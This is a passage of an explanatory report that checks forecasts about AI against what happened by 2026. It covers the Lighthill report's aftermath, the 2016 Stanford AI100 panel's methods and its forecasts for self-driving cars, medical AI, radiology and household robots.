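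Showing that this happened would take two kinds of evidence. The first is that the funder made cuts it would not have made without the report. The steer that Agar found makes this doubtful for Britain, but comparing the council's spending plans from before and after Lighthill's survey would be a better test. The second is that the cuts prevented or delayed results. The best way to test that would be to compare Britain with a country that started at the same level and kept funding the research.

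The United States is a poor comparison for judging the effect of the British cuts. Sutherland judged much British work to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories before the report came out, and Michie put the American effort at at least twenty times the British one. A British lag in 1982 would be little evidence that the cuts did harm unless the lag had grown. But the cuts can't explain why Lighthill's main forecast came true, because American researchers had far more money and didn't build a general-purpose system by 2000 either.

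Britain may still have lost researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, who did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, moved to the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain, and his work on neural networks later became central to modern AI. Lighthill had seen a place for theoretical work on such networks in category C, so if the report contributed to Hinton's departure, it harmed research that Lighthill had been willing to support.

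Machine translation is a better comparison, because Canada kept funding it after the Americans stopped. A Montreal group built the weather system, which worked well on short bulletins with a small vocabulary. The group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, and the project ended in 1981 without a usable system. This suggests the problem was hard even for researchers with money. The next big advance came around 1990, when IBM researchers had a computer learn translation from the records of Canada's parliament, which exist in both English and French. More American money after 1966 might have led to that work sooner, but the researchers would still have needed millions of translated sentences in computer-readable form.

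## Stanford's 2016 report on life in 2030: how the panel made its forecasts

In September 2016, a panel of 17 people, most of whom worked in AI, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The report was far more hopeful about AI than James Lighthill, who had judged the field alone and from outside it. It was produced for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to convene a new panel about every five years for at least a century. AI100's organisers hoped that later panels would learn from the first one's "failures and successes in accurately predicting" the course of AI.

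### The charge

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, started AI100. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the field's oldest scientific society, he gathered AI researchers to discuss how their work would affect society in the long term. The response persuaded him to make the exercise permanent, and he and Mary Horvitz endowed it in 2014. The endowment should keep the study going "for as long as Stanford exists", according to the slides of a talk by Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

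A standing committee of seven, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, wrote the panel's instructions in August 2015. *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, 2015) asked the panel to identify possible advances in AI over the next 15 years and their influence on daily life, and to help shape that future for the better. These two goals can conflict, since a forecast that encourages good decisions may not be the most accurate one. The committee warned that "surprises are also likely", including abilities that nobody had anticipated.

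For each area of life, the panel looked back 15 years and then forward 15 years, to 2030.

The committee had considered asking for a survey of AI's subfields, or a study of one technology or one industry. It chose daily life in a city because the uses of AI affect one another there. For example, the panel pointed out that cars that can drop off their passengers and park themselves legally would reduce cities' income from parking fines, an effect that a study of vehicles alone might have missed.

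The committee then narrowed the subject to a "typical North American city", because cities vary so much around the world and the panel had little time. This makes it harder to judge whether some of the forecasts have come true, because nobody said how large a typical city is, or how many cities must have a service before the typical one has it.

The study left out military uses of AI because it focused on city life. The committee said it did not mean to play down their importance.

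### The members and their employers

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the 17-member panel. Thirteen members, including Stone, worked at universities. Two were at Texas, two at MIT, and one each at Harvard, Columbia, Johns Hopkins, Berkeley, Washington, Southern California, British Columbia, Bar-Ilan in Israel and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, Astro Teller of X (the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company) and Oren Etzioni of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Most of the panel's members were AI researchers, but a few came from law, economics and policy.

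Several panel members had worked on the kinds of technology they were forecasting. Teller's laboratory was developing Google's self-driving cars, and Brooks had co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The pages on security cite a book by panel member Milind Tambe, and those on poor communities describe a project at his university laboratory to spread health information among homeless young people. People like this know the practical obstacles better than outsiders do, but they also have more reason than most to believe the work will succeed.

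In the preface, the committee described the panel's members as diverse in specialty and region. But Grosz and Stone (2018) acknowledged in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the rush to assemble the panel had left it less varied in both respects than they wanted, as some readers had noticed. Only two members worked outside North America.

### Agreed prose without numbers

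The committee had expected to have several years to prepare, but public interest in AI was growing so fast that it shortened the schedule. The panel started in autumn 2015 with a series of online brainstorming sessions. Members looked for the areas of city life where AI seemed likeliest to make a difference by 2030, and settled on eight "domains":

- transportation
- home and service robots
- health care
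- education
- low-resource (poor) communities
- public safety and security
- employment and the workplace
- entertainment

The panel met at a conference in February 2016 and spent a full day drafting the text. The members revised the drafts over the following months, and at a last meeting in July they chose the main messages to print in the margins.

A panel that picks its subjects by expected impact will tend to miss the surprises the committee had warned about. The report had no domain for scientific research or computer programming, for instance.

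Grosz and Stone mention no vote, questionnaire or rule for combining the members' opinions, and the published text gives no probabilities. The official citation lists the chair first and the other 16 authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell who wrote which part. If Brooks and Teller disagreed by ten years about when some robot would arrive, readers wouldn't see it in the text, just as they couldn't see the disagreement on Kent's board in the sentence about Yugoslavia.

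Grosz and Stone do describe one rule. The panel gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment. But nobody can identify an excessive forecast without already having a fair idea of the right answer. RAND's organisers had asked people who gave unusual dates for their reasons, and had published the spread of dates. The 2016 panel left no such record, so later readers can't find out whether any member expected something like ChatGPT by 2022.

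### From "will" to "will not"

The panel's statements about the future differ a good deal in strength. The table gives an example of each main type.

| Strength | Example | What makes it hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "Special purpose robots will deliver packages, clean offices, and enhance security." | It gives no quantity, so a few robots in a few buildings might be enough. |
| Probable | "AI will likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term." | It doesn't say when the near term ends. |
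| Conditional | Classroom use of AI is likely to grow significantly, "provided" that schools can combine it meaningfully with face-to-face learning. | Nobody defined a meaningful combination. |
| Negative | "Formal education will not disappear." | It is easy to score, but hardly anyone expected the opposite. |

In many other sentences, the panel wrote only what AI "could", "may" or "promises to" do. The panel had been asked for possible advances, so this was reasonable, but such sentences can hardly turn out false. Even the chair's summary was very safe. Stone said specialised applications would become "both increasingly common and more useful by 2030", according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*.

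The strength of the panel's wording is a poor guide to how open a forecast was to being proved wrong. Its hedged forecast that the next 15 years "will probably not bring fully automated radiology" is one of the more open, because it has a date and a fairly clear meaning, and many people in 2016 would have disagreed with it.

Some forecasts also vary in strength between parts of the document, which has a summary, a five-page overview and a long main text. The overview includes the condition about face-to-face learning in its forecast about AI in the classroom, but the main text repeats nearly the same forecast without it. The panel also wrote in one place that good education "will always require" active human teachers, and in another that computers are "not likely to fully replace" them.

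### The premises

The forecasts depend on a few beliefs about the technology, most of which the panel stated. The most important was that no general-purpose AI existed. Engineers built each system for a particular job, which took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was accurate in 2016, and the panel extended it to the future by predicting growth in "similarly targeted applications".

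Grosz and Stone still held this view two years later. They wrote that a general-purpose capability that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". They added that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, though it is tempting to think that AI that can help with the first should be able to do the second.

ChatGPT appeared four years later. General-purpose models like it can draft a letter, write a program and explain homework, so for work done mostly in language, the premise failed about halfway between the charge and 2030. It held up better for machines that move, because a car and a laundry robot still need different hardware and a lot of separate testing.

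The panel also expected older kinds of AI to return. By 2016 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had displaced methods such as logical reasoning, theorem proving and planning. The panel thought researchers would come to see the "inevitable limitations" of purely end-to-end systems, in which one network learns every step from raw input to final output, such as from a camera image to a turn of the steering wheel. Some older methods did return. For example, theorem-proving software now checks proofs that neural networks generate. But the biggest advances after 2016 came from larger networks trained on more data, contrary to what the panel's remark suggested.

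The panel also assumed that progress would be gradual. It wrote that AI does not deliver life-changing products "as a bolt from the blue", although a small improvement could occasionally make a game-changing application possible. This view was more confident than the charge or the 2009 panel's findings, which Horvitz summarised on a slide with the advice to "be ready for jump" in what machine learning could do. ChatGPT fits both descriptions to some extent. Its makers had improved the underlying models step by step for years, but most of the public had never used anything like it.

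The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to do so soon. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the panel had offered no argument or evidence for this claim. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that the panel members were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

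Russell reads a sentence about robots like those in films broadly, as a claim that human-level AI is impossible. But he is right that the panel didn't support it, and it also fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence. A few pages later, the panel wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, not in kind. If so, it is hard to see why machines should have to stop at the human level.

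Members of the 2009 panel had disagreed about whether to worry about superintelligence, according to Horvitz's slides. The 2016 report doesn't mention any such disagreement. Stone told the New York Times that it had been "a conscious decision not to give credence to" the idea of a singularity, a point at which machines become more intelligent than people and possibly a danger to them.

### One application at a time

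If success in one use of AI is a poor guide to success in another, a forecaster has to consider each use separately, as the panel did. For each domain, it described progress since about 2000 and listed what had recently become available, such as cheap sensors, large data collections and better speech recognition. It then looked for the obstacle most likely to slow progress. For cars and robots, this was making safe and reliable hardware. In health care and education, it was getting machines to work smoothly with doctors and teachers, and in policing and poor communities, it was gaining public trust.

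The panel did not assume, for example, that the explosive progress in software for labelling ordinary photographs would carry over to X-rays. It reasoned that most hospital archives had only recently gone digital, that privacy rules made it hard to pool images, and that telling a liver from a kidney is much easier than deciding whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer. A radiologist would also still have to look at the images, so a hospital would save little by buying the software.

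This approach accounts for factors that affect deployment, such as hospital budgets and privacy rules, which extrapolating from test results alone would have missed. Separate forecasts usually give some protection against error, because a mistake about schools needn't affect the forecast for taxis. But all eight domains relied on the same premises, so one general-purpose model could upset the forecasts for schools, offices, clinics and entertainment at the same time.

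The panel also took mostly an inside view, which means it forecast from the details of the case rather than from how similar cases had turned out. It did note that early hopes for home robots had "not materialized", and that few people in 2000 had predicted that mainstream companies would be deploying self-driving cars by 2015. Over the previous 15 years, then, experts had been too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. The panel could have used this record to put a range of dates around its own forecasts, but it gave none, even for its boldest prediction, that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace".

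### Aims and warnings

The panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. It wanted to replace ideas from films and novels with an accurate picture of AI, partly because it thought fear could do harm. It warned that if society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and would hinder work on safety.

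The panel was just as worried about poor regulation. It said that rules that stifled innovation or drove it abroad would be counterproductive, and that opposition to AI based on misunderstanding would be "a tragic mistake". The members reported a consensus that governments should not try to regulate AI as a whole, because AI "isn't any one thing" and its risks in driving differ from its risks in lending. They preferred separate rules for each industry. In support, they cited a study of privacy law in five countries, which found that detailed rules in Spain and France had encouraged companies merely to avoid fines. Companies in the United States and Germany, where the goals were vaguer but enforcement was meaningful, had taken more responsibility for privacy. Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the study, sat on AI100's standing committee.

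The panel's advice went beyond the industry's case against regulation. It asked governments to hire more people who understood AI, and called for more public and private money for research into AI's social effects. It also wanted to remove legal obstacles for academics and journalists who take apart companies' software to test it for bias or danger. Many companies would not welcome that change.

Still, the aims may have affected the forecasts. Lighthill's pessimism could have helped fulfill itself by discouraging funders. AI100's panel feared that other people's pessimism would do the same, so it had a motive to be encouraging, though this doesn't prove that anyone wrote a rosier forecast than they believed.

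The forecast's conditions also make it hard to test. The panel wrote that AI could improve the health of millions, but only if it won the trust of doctors, nurses and patients, and if "policy, regulatory, and commercial obstacles" were removed. These obstacles were real, but citing them lets the forecast's defenders blame regulators if medical AI disappoints by 2030 and still take credit if it succeeds. To prevent that, the panel would have had to say which rules needed to change and by when.

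### Reception

The report came out on 1 September 2016, and Grosz and Stone list coverage by the New York Times, the BBC, NPR and others. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, John Markoff's article in the New York Times, connected the report to talks among Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft about a joint group on AI ethics. Horvitz, who had funded AI100, was taking part in the talks for Microsoft. Markoff wrote that one of the industry's main concerns was that regulators would step in. He also wrote that the panel thought it would be impossible to regulate AI, which overstates the panel's position. Stone told him, "We're not saying that there should be no regulation."

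Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you* called the report important for researchers and policymakers. It said it was unsurprising that AI researchers had concluded that others should leave their work unhindered, but allowed that they might be right. Its reporter also wrote that the panel did not expect high-skilled or low-skilled jobs to be affected. The panel had said something close to that about the effects of digital technology up to 2016, but it named radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners among those whose work might change in the future. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* noted that the panel had left the question of ethical standards to government, while the companies were trying to write their own.

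Grosz and Stone believed the report had helped shape White House workshops on AI and the publications that followed. One of these, published in October 2016, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). That is close to the Stanford panel's view, but many AI researchers held it at the time, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. A clearer sign of official interest came from Finland, whose prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. Teachers also used the report in AI courses.

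After criticism of the panel's make-up, the organisers added more people from the social sciences and humanities to the standing committee. They also started the AI Index, which has published yearly figures on AI since December 2017 that later panels can measure forecasts against. AI100 has since produced more reports, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) introduces the newest. Stone (2025) evaluates the original predictions and looks ahead another 15 years in *Artificial Intelligence*.

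## Self-driving cars: the 2016 report's boldest forecast

In September 2016, the AI100 panel wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". At the time, nobody in North America could hail a car with no driver in it. Google's test cars had covered roughly 1.5 million miles, about as far as 110 American motorists drive in a year.

### What the panel expected

The panel thought cars would come to drive better than people. City-dwellers would then own fewer cars, live further from work and spend their time differently. The panel expected that by 2030 self-driving vehicles would likely be picking up people and parcels on time in a typical North American city, and that this alone would change how the city looked "as traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete".

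That last claim comes from the panel's overview. In the main text, the panel wrote that the effect on total car use was hard to predict. Sharing cars might reduce the miles driven, but they might increase if cars drove empty between passengers and people were willing to commute further, which could make traffic jams worse.

The panel's confidence came largely from recent history. In 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none finished the course. Eight years later, Google's cars were driving on public roads. The panel wrote that once the hardware was safe and robust enough, self-driving cars might enter daily life suddenly enough to surprise the public.

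### The figure borrowed from Business Insider

The panel also mentioned a much earlier date: "A recent report predicts self-driving cars to be widely adopted by 2020." The footnote cites a Business Insider article by John Greenough, which forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by that year.

Business Insider counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction" as self-driving, according to The Drive's *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. This included cars with the driver-assistance systems that Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti were already selling, which need a person to watch the road. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars to appear in 2019, still with someone behind the wheel for legal reasons. It did not expect large numbers of truly driverless cars until well after 2020.

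The growth rate confirms that the forecast was mostly about driver assistance. The Drive reports a rate of 134% a year over five years, which implies a starting figure of about 140,000 cars (10 million ÷ 2.34⁵), whereas Google had only a few dozen driverless prototypes.

By Business Insider's definition, the forecast may well have come true, because many ordinary models could stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead by 2020. But the panel left out that definition and described 10 million cars, less than 1% of the world's total, as wide adoption. The panel had made the necessary distinction one paragraph earlier, when it called Google's cars completely autonomous and Tesla's semi-autonomous.

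Fortune (2016) reported that in June 2016 the research firm IHS Automotive made a slower forecast of nearly 21 million self-driving cars worldwide by 2035, which was much higher than previous estimates. The two forecasts seem hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the number of such cars would reach 10 million by 2020 and then only about double over the next 15 years.

It is less clear that the borrowed date anchored the panel's own forecast. The panel attributed the 2020 date to someone else, and Google's progress could have led it to write "soon be commonplace" anyway. But the panel did use the date in its reasoning in the next paragraph, where it described what would follow if people adopted the cars "with the predicted speed".

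The 10 million figure spread, though not necessarily because of the panel. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated it and credited Business Insider directly. Stanford Magazine used it in a headline about how many self-driving cars could be on the roads within two years.

### Company promises and Brooks's dates

Companies were promising even more. Tesla planned to have a car drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that people were two years away from sleeping in their cars, according to Fortune (2017). Kyle Vogt, who ran General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, announced that GM could mass-produce a car designed to work without a driver, but admitted that the software and the law weren't ready.

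Rodney Brooks, a member of the Stanford panel, has kept a list of twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018, 16 months after the panel's report, and has scored them every year since. The table lists five of them.

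| Event | Brooks's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, opened one in the Phoenix area in 2020. |
| Such services in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed ten areas in 2026. |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 13 to 15 areas in November 2026. |
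| A taxi service that picks up and drops off anywhere within a set area of a major city | Not before 2032 | By the start of 2025, Waymo had something very close to this in San Francisco. |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No American city has seriously considered it. |

Brooks doesn't accept that Waymo's service disproves his 2021 and 2032 dates, because remote staff sometimes help the cars. The staff don't steer, but they can, for example, tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light. Brooks argues that this isn't what people meant by "driverless" in 2018. But a passenger in San Francisco can order a car and ride across the city with nobody at the wheel. On an ordinary reading of "driverless", Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about such a service.

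Brooks was much better on how quickly the services would spread. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he declared the 50-city prediction safe about 18 months early, even counting services that use remote helpers. Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Most of Brooks's predictions are also easier to get right than ordinary forecasts. A prediction of "not before 2028" will be correct whether the event happens in 2029 or never. Of the 18 entries in his table on cars, only the ban on human drivers also has a date by which he expected it to happen, and he now thinks that date is in "grave danger".

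Brooks's dates are hard to reconcile with "soon be commonplace", a phrase in the report he had signed. He may have changed his mind in those 16 months or disagreed with the sentence all along.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in two years, from about 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that the same growth could take them to a million by early 2026. Growth slowed instead. In November 2026 Waymo was giving just over half a million rides a week, roughly double the April 2025 figure, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

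Waymo counts 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the number as 15 metropolitan areas.

No other American company is close. GM suspended Cruise in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and closed the business a year later. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver on board or in a car right behind it.

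China has driverless taxis on a similar scale. Baidu, the search company, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. The Stanford forecast covered only North America, but driverless taxis were also a tiny part of transport in China, which has different regulators and about four times as many people as the United States.

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Comparing crash rates is difficult because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't really crashes, then judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human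 drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The difference was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse. IIHS found 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries overall. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer, based on more than 270 million miles up to June 2026.

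Waymo's freeway service has gone less well. The company first offered freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. It stopped the rides in May 2026, after cars had driven into closed construction zones more than a dozen times, and gradually brought them back from late July. On 5 November three cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

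### The share of American trips

The United States has about 348 million people. In recent federal surveys, they averaged between 2 and 3.5 trips a day, counting every journey by car, bus, bicycle or on foot. That makes roughly 5 to 8.5 billion trips a week. Half a million Waymo rides are therefore about one trip in 10,000 to 17,000, or at most 0.01%. Some rides carry several passengers, and Zoox adds a few more rides, but neither changes the result much.

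Waymo's share of the distance Americans drive is also small. In June 2026 Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 0.006% of the roughly 63 billion miles Americans drive weekly.

The share is higher where Waymo operates. In the four areas that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles over at most four years, or at least 55 billion miles a year. Waymo now drives a little over 200 million miles a year. Even if all of those miles were in the four areas, that would be only about 0.4% of the traffic there.

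Driverless taxis would have to more than triple their rides every year to carry 1% of American trips by the end of 2030. If Waymo's rides kept doubling every 19 months, it would provide about 3 million a week by then, or about 0.05% of American trips.

### Why it has taken so long

One reason is rare events. In November 2025 Brooks was taking delivery of a nine-foot load outside his San Francisco house. The load stuck out past the side of the lorry, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. He thought any human driver would have understood and turned round. Each such situation is rare, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will meet a one-in-a-million-miles problem about four times a week.

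Rare events can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it had to suspend the service.

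Showing that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about e^(−n/80 million), which falls to 5% at 240 million miles. A company would therefore need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate, and more if anyone died. Google's 1.5 million miles in 2016 were far too few. Waymo has since driven more than 240 million, but Bryan Reimer of MIT points out that its software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may not show how safe the current cars are. The evidence on injuries is already much stronger because injuries are far more common than deaths.

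The cost is harder to judge from outside. Driverless taxis are supposed to be cheaper because nobody has to pay a driver, but Waymo pays remote staff, and it pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether the business makes money, but companies don't publish that rate. At the start of 2026, Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year, compared with the $5.6 billion it had raised to expand.

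Regulation has caused some of the delay, but less than the companies' critics and defenders often suggest. In 2016 only four American states had rules for testing self-driving cars. Since then regulators have let Waymo carry paying passengers in several states. California's freeway ban followed repeated failures to fix a specific fault.

Finally, the panel's idea of a sudden arrival fits an app better than a taxi fleet. Waymo opens one city at a time, starting with human drivers in the cars, and it needs depots, cleaners and chargers in each place. It has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Its cities now include Houston and Nashville, according to Waymo (2026). At the start of the year, Brooks noted that Waymo was in, or had promised to enter, ten cities, none of which regularly gets much snow, unlike many typical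 North American cities.

### How the transport forecasts stand

The panel gave no date for "soon", so the table uses 2030, the report's horizon year.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become better drivers than people. | True of Waymo on most measures where it operates, with remote help. Construction zones remain a weakness. | On course |
| The borrowed forecast: self-driving cars are widely adopted by 2020. | The only public driverless service in the US that year was around Phoenix. | Wrong |
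| Autonomous transport is commonplace. | It carries at most 0.01% of American trips. | Off course |
| City-dwellers own fewer cars. | Waymo's fleet is far too small to have replaced many private cars. | Off course |
| Traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete. | Waymo's own cars have caused jams, including one lasting hours on 4 July 2026. | Off course |
| Services like Uber help to bring in self-driving cars. | Driverless cars arrived as taxis, and people in Austin and Atlanta book Waymos through Uber. | Borne out |
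| People help the cars remotely as well as on board. | Waymo's remote staff do this every day. | Borne out |
| Flying quadcopters do not become a common means of transport. | No air taxi was in commercial service by mid-2026. | On course |

The rating for "commonplace" is the most debatable. Driverless cars are already an ordinary sight in San Francisco, and by 2030 that could be true of dozens of cities. But the panel expected people to give up their cars and move further from work, which would require driverless cars to carry a large share of trips. By that standard, the forecast for deployment is far from being met, though the panel was much closer on what the cars would be able to do.

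The forecast about flying vehicles deserves more credit than most negative forecasts, because many investors bet against it. In 2022 analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, predicted that electric air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. Brooks puts the actual revenue from flights at zero. Two German developers, Volocopter and Lilium, became insolvent. The American company Joby flew a piloted aircraft between two places in Dubai in November 2025, and its rival Archer promised paid flights for the second half of 2026. Even if both succeed, air taxis are very unlikely to be common by 2030.

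The panel made this forecast less clear by listing "flying vehicles" elsewhere among the likely features of a city in 2030. It may have meant delivery drones, which already serve some American suburbs. The panel was clear about passenger transport. It added that widely used vehicles in 2030 would probably look and work much like those of 2016, and most of Waymo's cars so far have been Jaguars with extra sensors.

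## Health care, robots, schools and policing: the 2016 report's other forecasts

The AI100 panel covered eight areas of city life, including transport. It was more cautious about the other seven, and as of December 2026 most of those forecasts look better than its forecast that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". Its biggest miss was that it never discussed the possibility of one program that can write essays, fix software and prove theorems.

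### Assistants for doctors

Doctors listen to a patient's symptoms and match them to the diseases they know. The panel suggested that software could do the matching while the doctor supervised, if there was enough data and if regulation, law and public attitudes did not prevent it.

In health care, AI has so far spread fastest in paperwork. In 2025 many clinics took up programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83% less time on notes, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the latest edition of the yearly figures that AI100 started. The evidence on AI's medical judgement is much weaker. The index describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Only 5% used real clinical data, and nearly half relied on exam-style questions, which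 don't test whether a program can pick out the relevant facts about a patient.

The panel complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, was slow to approve diagnostic software. The pace has since picked up. Youn counted 1,430 authorised devices with AI from 1995 to 2025, and MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports a record 331 for 2025 alone. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*).

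These figures show how many products companies may sell, which can be very different from how many hospitals use them. They also leave out a lot of the AI in health care. The FDA regulates only some of it as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and note-writing programs generally fall outside the rules.

The panel hoped the FDA might speed up initial approval of products if their makers reliably reported problems once they were on sale. The agency has since moved away from that approach, refusing a request to exempt radiology software from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It cited uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already in use.

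### Hinton and the radiologists

The panel wrote that the next 15 years would probably not bring fully automated radiology, but it expected AI to sort scans by urgency or give a second opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher, made a far bolder forecast the same year, telling a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

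The ten years are now up, and hospitals have expanded radiology training against Hinton's advice. American training posts in radiology rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number of practising radiologists grew from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025 and 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026. Training takes about five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have qualified around 2022, during a shortage.

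In 2025 Hinton explained that he had been talking only about analysing images, but his advice was about whether the job would exist. He had inferred how AI would be used directly from what he expected it to be able to do. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and in some cases carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Demand has also grown, with radiologists' caseloads rising 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

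Even the forecast about images is doubtful for some kinds of work. Hong, a radiologist, recently compared four AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of the reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained invented findings, according to the Radiological Society of North America. A hospital's results would therefore depend heavily on which model it bought.

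In mid-2026 several companies' report-drafting tools still lacked FDA authorisation, although some practices were using them in research studies, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). One of these tools, First Read, drafts a report on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist gives the final approval (Hall, 2026).

One exception to the panel's forecast is ChestLink, which European regulators cleared in 2022 to read chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. But it signs off only the X-rays it classes as normal and passes the rest to a person. Full automation in a typical American city by 2030 would require different payment rules as well as better software, so the panel's forecast is on course.

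### Robots and help for the elderly

The panel expected robots to deliver packages, clean offices and guard buildings. It thought technical problems and the price of reliable machinery would limit them to narrow jobs. But it noted that hundreds of laboratories had recently acquired cheap, safe robot arms, and it expected the resulting research on handling objects to reach homes "perhaps around 2025".

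Robots still succeed in only 12% of real household tasks such as folding clothes or washing dishes, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). They manage 89.4% in one set of software simulations, where difficulties such as wet plates or unfamiliar cupboards are absent unless somebody programs them in.

A few machines that handle objects did go on sale on time. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock started selling a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that can pick up socks. The same year the robotics company 1X took orders for a $20,000 humanoid robot, and planned to have remote staff guide it through chores it couldn't do alone. The panel got the year exactly right if a vacuum cleaner with an arm counts as "applicable in the home", but it was too early if the phrase means that a robot can do a useful range of chores.

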